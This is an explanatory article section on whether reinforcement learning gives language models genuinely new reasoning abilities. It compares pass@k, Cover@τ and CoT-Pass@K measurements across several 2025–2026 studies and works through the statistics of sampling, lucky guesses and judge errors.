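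Developers can also train models to control the length of their reasoning. *L1* (2025) used reinforcement learning to make a model follow a length given in its prompt. Models that had learned to write long chains also reasoned well in short ones, and did better than the much larger GPT-4o at the same length. Long reasoning had apparently taught them something they could still use with far fewer tokens.

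## What would count as a new ability

Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning adds no fundamentally new reasoning, while Abdulsalam and colleagues concluded that it builds new procedures. They disagree partly because they test for newness in different ways. A solution that appears after training could be new in any of these senses:

- The base model gives it a probability of zero.
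- The base model doesn't produce it within a stated number of attempts, such as 1,024.
- The procedure behind it is absent from the base model's outputs and from its training data.

### Why almost nothing has zero probability

To predict the next token, a model computes a score $s_i$ for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

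Exponentials are always positive, so apart from rounding in the computer's arithmetic, every token gets some probability and every text is possible. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even picking tokens at random would produce a correct solution, given an astronomical number of attempts. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, a particular 100-token solution would turn up about once in 10⁵¹⁸ attempts.

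Yue and colleagues can't mean "previously impossible" when they call an ability "new". By that definition, no training method could add anything, but they say that imitating a stronger model adds new reasoning patterns.

A token's chance of being sampled can be exactly zero when the sampling settings cut off unlikely tokens. Yue and colleagues used a common setting, top-p of 0.95, which keeps just enough of the most probable tokens to reach a combined probability of 95%. Suppose a base model has just added 51 and 67, and gives a new heading a probability of 0.97 and "Wait" a probability of 0.03. With this setting, it will never write "Wait" there, however many attempts it gets. But this zero comes from the sampler, and changing the setting removes it.

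### What a limited number of attempts can show

Fixing the number of attempts makes the test usable, but the result then depends on the number chosen. A model that solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent attempt has probability $1-(1-p)^k$ of solving it at least once in $k$ attempts.

| Chance per attempt | 16 attempts | 256 attempts | 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 14.9% | 92.4% | over 99.9% |
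| 0.001 | 1.6% | 22.6% | 64.1% |
| 0.0001 | 0.2% | 2.5% | 9.7% |

If the base model produces a solution with a probability of 0.001 per attempt, the solution will usually seem new to a researcher who stops at 256 attempts, even though it would usually appear within 1,024.

Failing every attempt doesn't prove much either. By a statistical rule of thumb, a model that fails all $k$ attempts could still have a true success rate as high as about $3/k$ (with 95% confidence), which is 2.3% after 128 failures and 0.3% after 1,024.

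### When steadier steps look like a new skill

A model that is fairly good at every step can still be very unlikely to complete a long solution. If errors are independent, a model that gets each step right 70% of the time completes a 20-step chain 0.08% of the time, compared with 36% for a model that gets each step right 95% of the time. Given 128 attempts at each problem, the less reliable model would fail every attempt on about nine in ten such problems. Training that only made its steps more reliable would therefore seem to have taught it something new.

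Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, say a model has gained a new capability when a problem moves from out of reach to solvable. They call a problem out of reach if the model's success rate is below 2.3%, and solvable if the rate is at least 12.5%, or one expected success in eight attempts. In their example, raising the reliability of each of five steps from 30% to 70% lifts the success rate from 0.24% to 16.8%, which is enough to count as a new capability.

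The study tested the idea on Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with four systems of algebra, designed so that the models could not have memorized the answers. The models were trained with GRPO for 100 steps on single operations only, then tested on problems with two to five operations. After training, they could solve some multi-step problems that they could not solve before. The product of a model's success rates on the individual operations predicted its success on whole problems well, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96.

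But whether these problems were out of reach depends on the number of attempts. Wang and colleagues write that a success rate of 0.24% results in no successes in 128 attempts, but a model with that rate would have a 27% chance of at least one success in 128 attempts and a 92% chance in 1,024. Yue and colleagues would probably count such a problem as one the base model could already solve.

Performing each step more reliably helps only if the model attempts every step. Before GRPO training on pairs, Yuan and colleagues' model often ignored the nesting of its string functions, so greater reliability alone can't explain its improvement.

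### Solutions that training loses

A count of solved problems can hide the fact that training made a model better at some problems and worse at others. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time, and training raises one rate to 90% and lowers the other to 0.01%. Average accuracy on a single attempt rises from 5% to 45%, while pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 51%. Yue and colleagues saw a milder version of this on the Minerva benchmark, where training increased both the number of problems with success rates near 100% and the number with success rates of zero.

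*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) sorts problems by how often the base model solves them and traces the losses to those it rarely solves. If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem and training samples eight attempts, all eight fail 92% of the time. According to the paper, the model can settle on a wrong approach before training samples a correct one. Wu and colleagues add that some trained models become less certain about individual tokens while their final answers become more alike, so varied wording doesn't mean a model is exploring different solutions.

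A trained model can gain a skill and still solve fewer problems in total. The pass@k comparison measures the net change, so it can't rule out gains on particular problems.

### Right answers by luck

Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random is right once in 1,000 attempts on average. Its chance of at least one correct answer in 1,024 attempts is 64.1%, the same as for a model that actually solves the problem once in 1,000 attempts. On a 30-problem exam, the guessing program would get at least one correct answer on about 19 problems. A model that can rule out some wrong answers would do even better without solving any of the problems.

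Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) give a more extreme case in *Beyond Pass@k*. On a set of probability problems with only 30 different answers, an untrained model reached 100% in 8,192 attempts. Random guessing among those answers would reach about 99% in 128 attempts.

They propose measuring the share of problems that a model solves in at least a fraction $\tau$ of its attempts, which they call Cover@τ. If $G(\tau)$ is that share, then

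$$\text{pass@}k = \int_0^1 k(1-\tau)^{k-1}\, G(\tau)\, d\tau$$

so pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all levels of reliability. At $k = 256$, about 92% of the weight falls on success rates below 1%, where luck matters most.

On mathematics problems unlike those used in training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 14.9% in at least a fifth of its attempts and 1.1% in at least four fifths. After GRPO, those shares rose to 22.7% and 12.0%. The trained model does better when problems must be solved with some reliability, but this comparison can't distinguish a lucky guess from a valid method that the model uses once in 200 attempts.

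Programming tests are much harder to pass by luck, and Yue and colleagues found that the starting models caught up with the trained ones on these tests too. But Wen and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which the trained model kept its lead on a newer set of programming problems. The findings therefore conflict even on tests where lucky guesses are unlikely.

### Requiring a correct chain

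Wen and colleagues proposed CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. If $D$ of $G$ attempts meet this standard, the chance that a random selection of $K$ attempts includes at least one of them is

$$\text{CoT-Pass@}K = 1 - \binom{G-D}{K} \Big/ \binom{G}{K}$$

For example, if 10 of 1,024 attempts reach the right answer but only one has sound reasoning, pass@256 is 94% and CoT-Pass@256 is 25%.

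One AIME problem is to find a bound on the diagonal of any rhombus whose corners lie on a certain hyperbola. The base model Qwen2.5-32B assumed the rhombus was a square, made another mistake, and still got the correct answer, 480. On another problem, it set up the wrong equations and wrote "after calculating the values" without calculating them, but still gave the correct answer, 104. These answers may have been in its training data, since the exam took place before the model's release.

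Wen and colleagues compared this model with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained with reinforcement learning, on five mathematics benchmarks. With ordinary pass@K, the base model matched or overtook the trained one, as Yue and colleagues had found. With CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and 2025 up to 1,024 attempts. The gap was larger on the 2025 exam, which the base model could not have seen. On MATH-500 and AMC23, another set of competition problems, the difference was less apparent because the base model soon found correct solutions. Training did not improve results on Minerva, which has many physics problems.

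They also offer a proof that GRPO makes correct chains more common if a correct chain is more likely than a flawed one to end in the right answer. Suppose 20% of all chains are correct, and 90% of correct chains and 10% of flawed ones end in the right answer. In a large group, correct chains then have an average advantage of about +1.46 and flawed ones about −0.36. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the condition can fail when a model's biases happen to give right answers. The proof is also consistent with the selection account, because GRPO can only strengthen correct chains that the model already writes sometimes.

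### Objections to judging the chain

Hundreds of thousands of solutions were too many to read, so Wen and colleagues had an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model check each chain three times. They reported results for chains that passed at least one, at least two, or all three checks, and reviewed some difficult cases by hand. If the model's errors were independent, a flawed chain with a 5% chance of passing each check would pass all three about once in 8,000 times. But the same model is likely to miss the same error each time, so flawed chains probably pass all three more often than that.

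The judge's mistakes also add up over many attempts, just as lucky guesses do. If a base model writes 100 flawed chains that reach the right answer, and the judge wrongly passes 1% of such chains, there is a 63% chance that at least one will pass. This would make the base model look better than it is.

A bias in the other direction seems more serious. The judge's instructions list missing steps and incomplete justification as errors, so a model that does a valid step implicitly can fail for leaving it out, while a model trained to write everything down passes. Some of the gap on AIME may therefore reflect how fully the models write out their reasoning.

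Yue and colleagues' reading of the models' chains of thought also suggests that the base model does more than guess. They looked at AIME 2024 problems that a model had solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts. The base model had at least one correct chain for five of the six problems they could judge, and the trained model for four of six. These samples are far too small to overturn Wen and colleagues' result, but they are hard to explain by a difference in luck alone.

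### Whether the procedure was there before

An experiment can establish that a procedure was absent from a model's training data only if that data is known. Abdulsalam and colleagues knew the training data for their letter grammar experiment, but not for Qwen3-4B. The fine-tuned Qwen model used none of the undemonstrated macros before GRPO, but nobody outside Alibaba can search all of its original training data. Most web-trained models have the same problem.

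Even with full records, researchers have to decide how different a procedure must be to count as new. A macro is a new single move, but it combines rules the model had already learned. A test that excluded combinations of known steps seems too strict, because it would also exclude most human mathematics.

Some researchers look for new procedures inside the network instead. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports 13 features, or recurring patterns in the hidden states, whose link to reasoning was near zero early in reinforcement learning and clearly positive by the end. It concludes that training appears to build the corresponding behaviours from scratch. But a feature for checking results may stay inactive because the early model rarely checks its results. Running the early model on the later model's text would show whether the feature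 was already available.

A simpler control is to train with rewards that carry no information. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) reports that Shao and colleagues found in 2025 that random rewards could improve mathematical reasoning significantly. It says they attributed this to habits the model already had, such as reasoning in code. Random rewards can't teach a model which methods work, so an improvement that also appears with them is poor evidence of a new procedure.

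### The studies side by side

| Study | Test | Attempts | Training | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues | Solved within k attempts | Up to 1,024 | 450 steps in one mathematics run, 832 in one programming run | Mathematics, programming, pictures | Base model catches up or overtakes |
| Zhang and colleagues | Solved within k attempts | 256 | 460 steps | AIME | About level |
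| Wang and colleagues | Success rate above a threshold | 128 | 100 steps | Artificial algebra | Some problems become solvable |
| Dragoi and colleagues | Solved in a set share of attempts | Up to 8,192 | 30 passes over the data | OMEGA mathematics | Trained model ahead |
| Wen and colleagues | Correct chain and answer | Up to 1,024 | Over two weeks on 32 GPUs, in a rerun | Five mathematics benchmarks | Trained model ahead on AIME |
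| Abdulsalam and colleagues | Solved within k attempts, and procedure absent from training text | 1,024 before GRPO, 16 after | Over 12,500 iterations | Letter strings | New procedures |

Several of these disagreements disappear when the tests are considered separately. Much of what Wang and colleagues call a new capability is more efficient sampling in Yue and colleagues' terms. Wen and colleagues reproduced the pass@K results they criticise, but disagree about which successes should count. Abdulsalam and colleagues' result is also compatible with a base model catching up on AIME, because they trained for far longer, on a task that required shortcuts and where guesses rarely worked.

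The studies of web-trained models still differ in training length. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), short training mostly taught the model the required format. Training for another 2,000 steps from an apparent plateau raised accuracy, measured with format errors ignored, from 30.0% to 40.8%. ProRL's claim to go beyond its starting model also depends on prolonged training. Yue and colleagues' much shorter runs can't refute that claim, but higher accuracy after longer training doesn't establish it either.

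The open question is whether long training lets a web-trained model solve problems by valid reasoning that its base model wouldn't find in any practical number of attempts. Formal proofs would test this better than AIME answers, because a proof-checking program rejects lucky guesses and flawed steps, whatever the writing style. Researchers could then give the base model 100,000 attempts at each theorem without relying on a language model to grade the results.
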